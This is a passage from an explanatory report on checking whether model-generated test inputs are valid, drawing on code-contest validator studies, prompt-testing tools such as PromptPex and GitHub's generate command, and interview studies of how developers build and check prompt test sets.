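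An experiment on the recent problems comes closer to isolating the validator's effect. When Zhou and colleagues stopped using the 40 inputs to choose among candidate validators, the share of correct programs that failed rose from 1.2% to 1.3%. That change is well within the margin of error, so the selection step made little measurable difference to the test results with GPT-5, the strong model they used. This result doesn't measure how many inputs the validators misclassified.

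Invalid inputs can do far more damage when nobody filters them. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on 1.18 million tests in the original CodeContests dataset that were generated by altering existing inputs, and only 67.1% passed. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the original tests rejected at least 90% of correct programs. They attribute this to invalid inputs and to problems with several right answers, of which the dataset accepted only one.

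### Attempts to break validators

A validator that has passed a fixed set of examples may still fail on others, so in *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) have an agent attack it. In a *bypass attack*, the agent writes an invalid input, such as one with a number just above the limit, and tries to make the validator accept it. In a *rejection attack*, the agent writes a valid but unusual input, such as a list with one item, and tries to make the validator reject it. The agent corrects the validator after each successful attack.

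If the agent is wrong about whether its attack input is valid, it will change a validator that was already correct. Shi and colleagues therefore reviewed every validator that the agent had changed. In fewer than 5% of cases, experts had to write or repair the validator or the answer checker, mostly for the hardest problems. One of their examples is a guarantee that a network contains a route visiting every point exactly once. This guarantee is short and unambiguous, but checking it can be as hard as solving a contest problem.

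Shi and colleagues then ran the corrected validators on earlier datasets. The validators classified 71.4% of the tests in CodeContests as valid, 97.3% of those in HardTests and 99.7% of those in CodeContests+. The CodeContests figure is close to the 67.1% that Wang and colleagues found on a larger set of problems, which suggests that most of the rejected tests were invalid. All the tests in CodeContests+ had already passed that dataset's own validators, so the 99.7% is the closest available measure of how accurate those validators were. About one in 300 of the tests they accepted was invalid by the later standard. This figure doesn't measure how many valid tests they discarded, and mistakes common to both sets of validators would not show up in it.

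On problems that need a special program to check the answers, using the corrected validators to remove invalid tests lowered the share of wrong programs that the test suite caught from 82.18% to 82.08%. Some wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs, so they had been counted as caught even though no valid test exposed their bugs. The drop is small because few invalid tests remained in CodeContests+, but it could be large in a less carefully filtered suite.

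In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested validators on illegal inputs that another model had written. They mainly wanted to find wrong programs that AtCoder, a contest site, had accepted as correct. Five coding agents wrote new tests for 106 problems, which Xie and colleagues ran on 20,375 accepted programs. They counted a failure only if a validator had approved the input. A model wrote each AtCoder validator from the problem statement alone. Before use, each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one.

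To look for false acceptances, a model from a different family wrote illegal inputs without seeing the validators:

- 354 were malformed, for example cut short or with text in place of a number.
- 62 had the right format but broke a rule, for example by repeating a number in a list that must contain each number once.

The validators rejected all 62 of them. The second result is more impressive, because inputs that look right are harder to reject, but it is also less certain. Even if the 62 inputs were a random sample, validators that wrongly accept nearly 5% of such inputs could have made no errors on them. The inputs also came from only 18 problems.

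The audit confirmed 906 faulty programs but dropped another 1,094 because they had failed only on illegal inputs. Some of those may have real bugs that a legal input would expose, so Xie and colleagues call 906 a minimum. In a separate check, illegal inputs made up only 0.08% to 3.79% of each agent's tests, but a single illegal input can make hundreds of correct programs fail.

### When a strict validator is harmless

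Xie and colleagues argue that a validator error threatens their result only if the validator accepts an illegal input. A correct program may fail on that input, so the audit may report a bug that doesn't exist. If the validator rejects a legal input, the audit may miss a bug, but the bugs it reports are still real.

This is sound for an audit that reports a minimum number of faulty programs. Tests of a prompt usually produce a failure rate. A strict validator lowers that rate when it rejects mainly failing tests, but it can also raise it. In the earlier example of 16 failures in 80 valid tests, wrongly rejecting 20 tests that the model would have passed raises the rate from 20% to 27% (16 of 60). This overstates how often the model fails, even though every recorded failure is real.

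A validator can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model tags compounds such as "ice cream" correctly, a cheaper one doesn't, and they differ in no other way. A validator that rejects every compound hides this difference, and the developer may choose the cheaper model for software that receives compounds every day.

False acceptances also have less predictable effects on prompts than on contest programs. If the model under test answers the invalid input "The dog barked; cat" with NN, the output complies, so the test slightly lowers the non-compliance rate instead of adding a false failure. The rate rises only if the model adds something the prompt forbids, such as an explanation that "cat" is missing from the sentence.

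Each validator has to accept all of AtCoder's official inputs, which also protects the audit against badly over-strict validators. Most prompts have no such collection. Xie and colleagues say they haven't extended their method to tasks with only a written specification, which is what prompts usually are. The closest substitute is a set of known-valid inputs from real use, which should include unusual ones such as compounds.

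### Constraints with more than one reading

A program can enforce a constraint only after somebody has decided exactly what it means. A review in Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *DATALOGBENCH*, shows that written descriptions often leave more to decide than their writers realise. In the benchmark, models turn plain-language questions into programs in Datalog, a language of logical rules. A program counts as correct only if its output exactly matches that of a reference program, so each question must have a single right answer. Li and colleagues wrote the questions to meet this requirement and checked them against the reference programs.

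They then gave 24 of the task descriptions to three outside reviewers who had not seen the reference programs. All three considered 11 of the descriptions complete. For another 11, at least one reviewer thought the description left the answer open. For the last two, the reviewers' only questions were about specialist knowledge. The reviewers may have been overcautious, since their task was to look for gaps. Still, the people who wrote these descriptions were trying to be exact, and most prompts are written with less care.

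The reviewers also received six descriptions from which Li and colleagues had secretly deleted an important sentence. Two reviewers marked all six as incomplete, but the third marked only three. A careful reader can fill a gap with a reasonable assumption without noticing. A model probably arrives at "a single word" for the part-of-speech prompt the same way.

If a description has two reasonable readings, a grader that accepts only one will mark some defensible programs as wrong. Similarly, a validator may reject a defensible answer such as "ice cream" if the developer hasn't decided whether compounds count.

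Several readers can also misread a sentence in the same way, even when it has only one correct reading. For one AtCoder problem, Xie and colleagues had a model write a new solution to check the programs that the audit had flagged. The model misread the problem, and its solution had the same error as those programs. A brute-force calculation, which tries every possibility, showed that both were wrong. Prompts rarely allow such a calculation, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they have understood the constraint.

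Writing a constraint as code can reveal these questions, because the code has to handle each case in a definite way. But if a model writes the code, it may make these choices without mentioning them. A developer can ask the model to list its choices and, for each one, give an input that would get a different verdict under another reading of the constraint.

### Which prompt constraints a program can check

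The part-of-speech prompt suits a program well if the software always sends a sentence, a semicolon and a word. A simple validator needs three steps:

1. Split the input at its last semicolon, and reject it if either part is empty.
2. Divide the sentence into words and remove the punctuation around them.
3. Accept the input only if the second part exactly matches one of those words.

The validator compares whole words, so it accepts "The researchers documented carefully; carefully" and rejects "The researchers documented carefully; careful". It also rejects "She bought ice cream; ice cream", since no single word matches "ice cream". The second step keeps "dog's" as one word, so the validator rejects "The dog's bowl is empty; 's" too, even though the prompt has a tag for possessive endings. A developer who wants to accept either of these last two inputs can change the second or third step,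 and should add the input to the calibration set so that a later edit doesn't bring the mistake back.

The program can't check every constraint. The extracted input specification also requires natural-language text, but "Blorf snig the; snig" passes all three steps. A dictionary check would reject that text, but it would also reject "shenative", which a developer may want to keep.

The Shakespearean writing prompt has hardly any constraints that a program can check. A program can check that the request isn't empty or too long, but it can't reliably tell whether the user wants creative writing. A rule that requires the word "write" would accept "Write an excuse note for not doing my chores", but it would also accept "Write a Python function that sorts a list" and reject "I need a birthday verse for my aunt". Adding "need" and "verse" to the rule would make it accept the last request, but it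 would still misjudge many others. The program can't rely on the style of the request either, because users may ask in modern English. Sharma and colleagues met a similar limit when they tried to compile whole specifications into code.

The constraints in the prompts discussed so far range between these extremes:

| Constraint on the input | Can a program check it? | What still needs a decision |
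|---|---|---|
| A sentence and a word, separated by a semicolon | Yes | What to do with extra semicolons |
| The word occurs in the sentence | Yes | Whether compounds and word endings count |
| At most 80 words | Yes | Whether the limit applies to the input at all |
| Natural-language text | Only roughly | How to treat made-up words and typing errors |
| A news article (genre) | No | Whether reviews and opinion pieces count |
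| A banking question (topic) | No | Where general help ends and financial advice begins |
| A request for creative writing (intent) | No | Whether practical notes and letters count |

With the image prompt's ambiguous 80-word limit, a program would count the words perfectly and might still reject every long description by mistake.

For a prompt with both kinds of constraint, a developer can run the program first and leave the remaining constraints to a model or a person. In the earlier example of 100 generated tests, the validator kept 72 valid tests and 5 of the 20 invalid ones. Suppose that validator is a model, and a program first removes 12 of the invalid tests and no valid ones. If the model still accepts a quarter of the invalid tests it checks, it will keep 2 of the remaining 8, along with the same 72 valid tests. By the filtering formula, the share of valid tests rises from 93.5%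 to 97.3%. The real gain may be smaller, because the invalid tests that get past the program are probably also the hardest for the model to recognise. The program also can't recover the eight valid tests that the model wrongly rejects.

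## What practice shows about constraints and generated tests

Until August 2025, developers had to install a research tool to get PromptPex's tests. That month GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added a version of the method to GitHub Models, its service for trying out language models.

### GitHub's generate command

The command, `gh models generate`, read a prompt file and wrote test cases and an evaluator for the outputs. The steps GitHub lists are mostly the same as PromptPex's. One difference is that a model first described the prompt's intent, and the generator received this description with both specifications. A second command ran the tests. GitHub's README links to a sample script that runs them whenever someone proposes a change to a prompt file.

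The evaluator scored outputs against the extracted output rules, which Sharma and colleagues had withheld from their compliance judge. A rule added by a developer would therefore affect the results, but so would one invented by the model, such as the rule for the news-sorting prompt that allowed only a category name.

An effort setting controlled how many tests the command generated. The low setting used at most three rules, so it would have left out at least one of the four rules in the part-of-speech prompt. The high setting put more effort into each rule and typically produced longer, more complex inputs.

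Developers could see and influence most of the steps. The command's code reference, pkg.go.dev's *generate* (2025), shows that each session's record held the intent, input specification, rules, inverse rules and tests. The command could load this record from a file, so developers could presumably correct a line by hand. The command also accepted separate instructions for each of these five steps.

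The command seems to have had no validator. Neither the record nor the instructions include a check of the test inputs, and the README's diagram of the process goes directly from the specifications to the tests. An internal check is possible, because the reference page covers only the parts of the code that other programs can use. A developer who never read the tests would probably have run whatever the generator wrote. Microsoft's glossary for PromptPex also treats test validity as a separate evaluation, and the tool can generate tests without it.

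The command lost its models within a year, when GitHub shut down GitHub Models for all customers. GitHub (2026) announced the retirement on July 1 and confirmed the shutdown on July 30. It gave no reason in the July notices, so the retirement isn't evidence against generated tests. PromptPex doesn't depend on the service. According to Microsoft's documentation, it reads the same prompt files and can use models from OpenAI or models on the developer's own computer.

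### Two readings of a failed test

Sharma and colleagues require tests from inverse rules to meet the input specification too, which they regard as a limitation because it restricts how hard the tests can be. An empty string might provoke the answer "CantAnswer", for instance, but it is outside the input domain, so the generator has to find a difficult valid input instead. GitHub's announcement and README both describe inverse rules differently, as a way "to test the prompt with invalid inputs". The paper's description probably fits GitHub's command too, since the README's diagram shows the generator receiving the input specification along with the inverse rules.

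The confusion is understandable because an inverse rule describes a forbidden *output*. PromptPex's logged run also labels such tests "Expected error.", which could suggest that something was wrong with the input.

The two readings lead developers to different conclusions from the same result:

| Result of a test from an inverse rule | Developer who expects invalid inputs | Developer who expects valid inputs |
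|---|---|---|
| "Play stopped when the rain came; Play" produces "NN or VB" | Blames the input and deletes the test, so the fault remains | Changes the prompt to ask for exactly one tag |
| "The dog barked; cat" produces an explanation that "cat" is missing | Checks the code that sends the input | Changes the prompt to handle an input that may never arrive |
| Every test passes | Believes that the prompt copes with invalid inputs, although the tests may have contained none | Believes that the prompt copes with difficult valid inputs |

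With the first result, a developer who follows GitHub's wording loses the kind of test that inverse rules are meant to produce. The second result shows that the paper's reading is safe only if the generator followed the specification. The third may do the most harm because developers rarely investigate tests that pass. A developer who believes that the prompt has handled invalid inputs correctly may decide not to filter them out before they reach it.

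A developer therefore has to judge each input directly, whatever kind of rule it came from. GitHub's test records had fields for the input, the expected output, the model's output, the generator's reasoning and the scenario, but none for the rule behind the test. A developer couldn't pick out the tests that came from inverse rules and review them first, unless the rule appeared in the generator's reasoning.

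### What developers' prompts say about their inputs

The part-of-speech prompt is a benchmark without users, so it can't show how developers usually describe valid input. For *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected 2,087 prompts that developers shared on a public site run by LangChain, which makes tools for building software on language models. The prompts cover fields from finance and healthcare to horse racing. Each describes a task and contains at least one placeholder, which software replaces with data when the prompt runs.

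The dataset also contains 12,623 criteria for the outputs, or about six per prompt. GPT-4o wrote the criteria for these developer-written prompts. It drafted a list for each prompt, added requirements it had missed, and removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to check. The research team reviewed samples by hand. On 20 prompts, they added an average of 1.35 criteria to GPT-4o's first draft and removed 1.1. On 200 prompts with finished lists, they added fewer than 0.02 criteria per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

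These figures suggest that the finished lists contain few criteria that a careful reader would reject. They are weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because reviewers who start from a plausible list may overlook missing criteria. The reviewers also hadn't written the prompts, so they couldn't know what the developers had left unstated.

Vir and colleagues trained two small models on part of the dataset. The criteria these models produced scored about 21% higher than GPT-4o's on similarity in meaning to the reference lists. This advantage is hard to interpret because the models were trained on lists made by the same process as the reference lists, so they may have learned to imitate that process's output rather than to identify what developers want.

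The criteria fall into six categories: output structure, length, choice from fixed options, meaning, style, and avoidance of invented facts. Vir and colleagues took these categories from an earlier study that interviewed 51 developers about the constraints they wanted on outputs. GPT-4o had to assign every criterion to one of the six, so conditions on the input had no category. The dataset therefore can't be used to measure how often developers' prompts specify which inputs are valid.

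The examples in the paper suggest that prompts may specify little about their inputs. One prompt asks for up to five highlights from "given numerical tables", in a professional tone and based only on the information in the table. It sets several limits on the output, but its only constraint on the input is that the tables are numerical. A model extracting an input specification from this prompt would have to guess whether a table may be empty or contain a column of comments.

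A few examples aren't enough to answer the question, but a researcher could answer it by asking people to go through the same prompts and mark every phrase that limits the input. The results would probably vary by type of prompt. General-purpose chatbots, the largest group in the collection at 8.7%, need few input restrictions because users can send them almost anything.

### Finding the boundary through examples

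When a prompt states few of the developer's requirements, the developer has to supply the rest and may not have decided on them yet. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a system in which people work out their requirements by looking at examples, and build the prompt and its test set together.

The running example is a bank's chatbot that should answer finance-related questions and politely redirect all others. A model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that are likely to be difficult or ambiguous, such as "How should I manage my credit score while preparing for job applications?" Suppose the chatbot refuses because the question mentions employment. The developer marks the response as incorrect and gives a reason, such as that the chatbot should answer credit score questions even when they mention a job. The system writes three similar inputs so the developer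 can check whether the reason also applies to them. It then suggests a new line for the prompt, adds the labelled examples to the test set and runs the new prompt on the whole set. Another model judges the responses first, guided by the developer's earlier labels, and the developer can overrule it.

Lee and Kahng tested the system with 16 people recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, all of whom had some training in AI. Each participant wrote instructions for moderating comments on a campus forum and on a restaurant review site. They used the full system for one site and a plain prompt editor for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. They then labelled 20 real comments from each kind of site as acceptable or problematic, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the decisions that the finished prompt produced:

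| | Full system | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test inputs | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Test inputs that exposed a failure | 51.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompts that included concrete examples | 9 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Agreement with the participant's labels (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The difference in agreement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024), but the plain editor lacked the generated tests, the similar inputs and the suggested changes to the prompt, so the study can't show which of these helped. Participants also labelled the 20 comments after finishing the prompt, and judging a dozen generated cases may have moved their own standards towards those now in the prompt. Lee and Kahng would reasonably count this shift as a clearer policy, but it would raise agreement even if the prompt served the site no better.

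The study provides little evidence about whether inputs are valid. A moderation prompt has to handle almost any comment that a user can type, so participants decided which output was right. The interface has buttons for marking a response correct or incorrect, but none for marking an input as one that no user would send. A participant could leave such an input unlabelled, but that wouldn't record why.

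The paper also uses "validity" in a different sense. In a simulation where fixed rules replaced human participants, an input counted as "valid" if the model under test handled it wrongly according to those rules. By this measure, 63.5% of the system's inputs were valid, compared with 49.7% of inputs written to make the model fail and 3.1% of typical ones. These figures are therefore failure rates, and an absurd comment that no user would write could count as valid.

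PromptPex takes the opposite approach and has a model extract the boundary from the prompt before any tests exist. This can expose a guess such as "a single word", but reading a specification is less likely to reveal that a familiar term is ambiguous. Most developers would probably approve "finance-related questions" and see that people can apply the term differently only when given an example like the one about credit scores and job applications.

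Lee and Kahng also cite earlier research on *criteria drift*, in which people change their standards as they look at more outputs. If developers' standards shift like this, a specification they approved at the start will gradually stop matching what they want. The oldest labels in a growing test set may also reflect standards they have abandoned, so they would need to revisit both the specification and the test set.

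Generated examples can also miss the same things as an extracted specification, since both come from a model's reading of the prompt. One participant complained that examples generated together seemed similar to each other.

### How developers build and check test sets

Before building their system, Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners who worked on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. The practitioners' test sets were often informal, sometimes just a list of examples in a shared document. One practitioner described sessions of one or two hours in which three developers together sent the system about 100 queries, checked the logs, and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. Another said that human review was practical only about once a month, and that what mattered in the end was "more of a gut feeling".

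Teams with customer-facing products tested them with irrelevant and nonsensical questions, because real users "try anything". They checked whether the system recognised these questions and refused them informatively and consistently. For such products, a validator has to accept, as valid tests, questions that the system should decline.

The interviews describe how teams chose inputs and judged outputs, but not a separate check that the inputs were valid. Having no such check may be reasonable when developers write the tests themselves, since they know what the product receives. A model doesn't have this information, so if a team switched to generated tests without changing its routine, nobody would be checking the inputs.

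Five interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) also relied on interviews with practitioners, held between February and May 2025. The interviewer asked about evaluation methods, recurring difficulties, changes in strategy, organisational factors and tools. Participants could have mentioned invalid test inputs under several of these topics, but the interviewer didn't cover input validity separately. The interviews behind the PromptEvals categories concerned outputs rather than the validity of inputs. How often developers check generated inputs before running them remains an open question.

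Developers can report how much time they have for testing and whether a tool helps them think. In Lee and Kahng's study, 13 of the 16 participants agreed or strongly agreed that the full system helped them adapt the AI to their own criteria, while 4 said the same of the plain editor. Usage records could also show which lines of a specification developers correct and which tests they delete.

Neither kind of evidence measures a validator's accuracy, because a developer may be satisfied with a validator and use it heavily without noticing the valid tests it discards. Even a deleted test is ambiguous, since the developer may have considered the input invalid or may not have wanted to fix the failure.

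Session records like those from GitHub's command would make a direct measurement fairly easy, because they store the specification and the generated inputs together. Developers of real products could label a sample of these inputs, and researchers could compare the labels with a validator's results.
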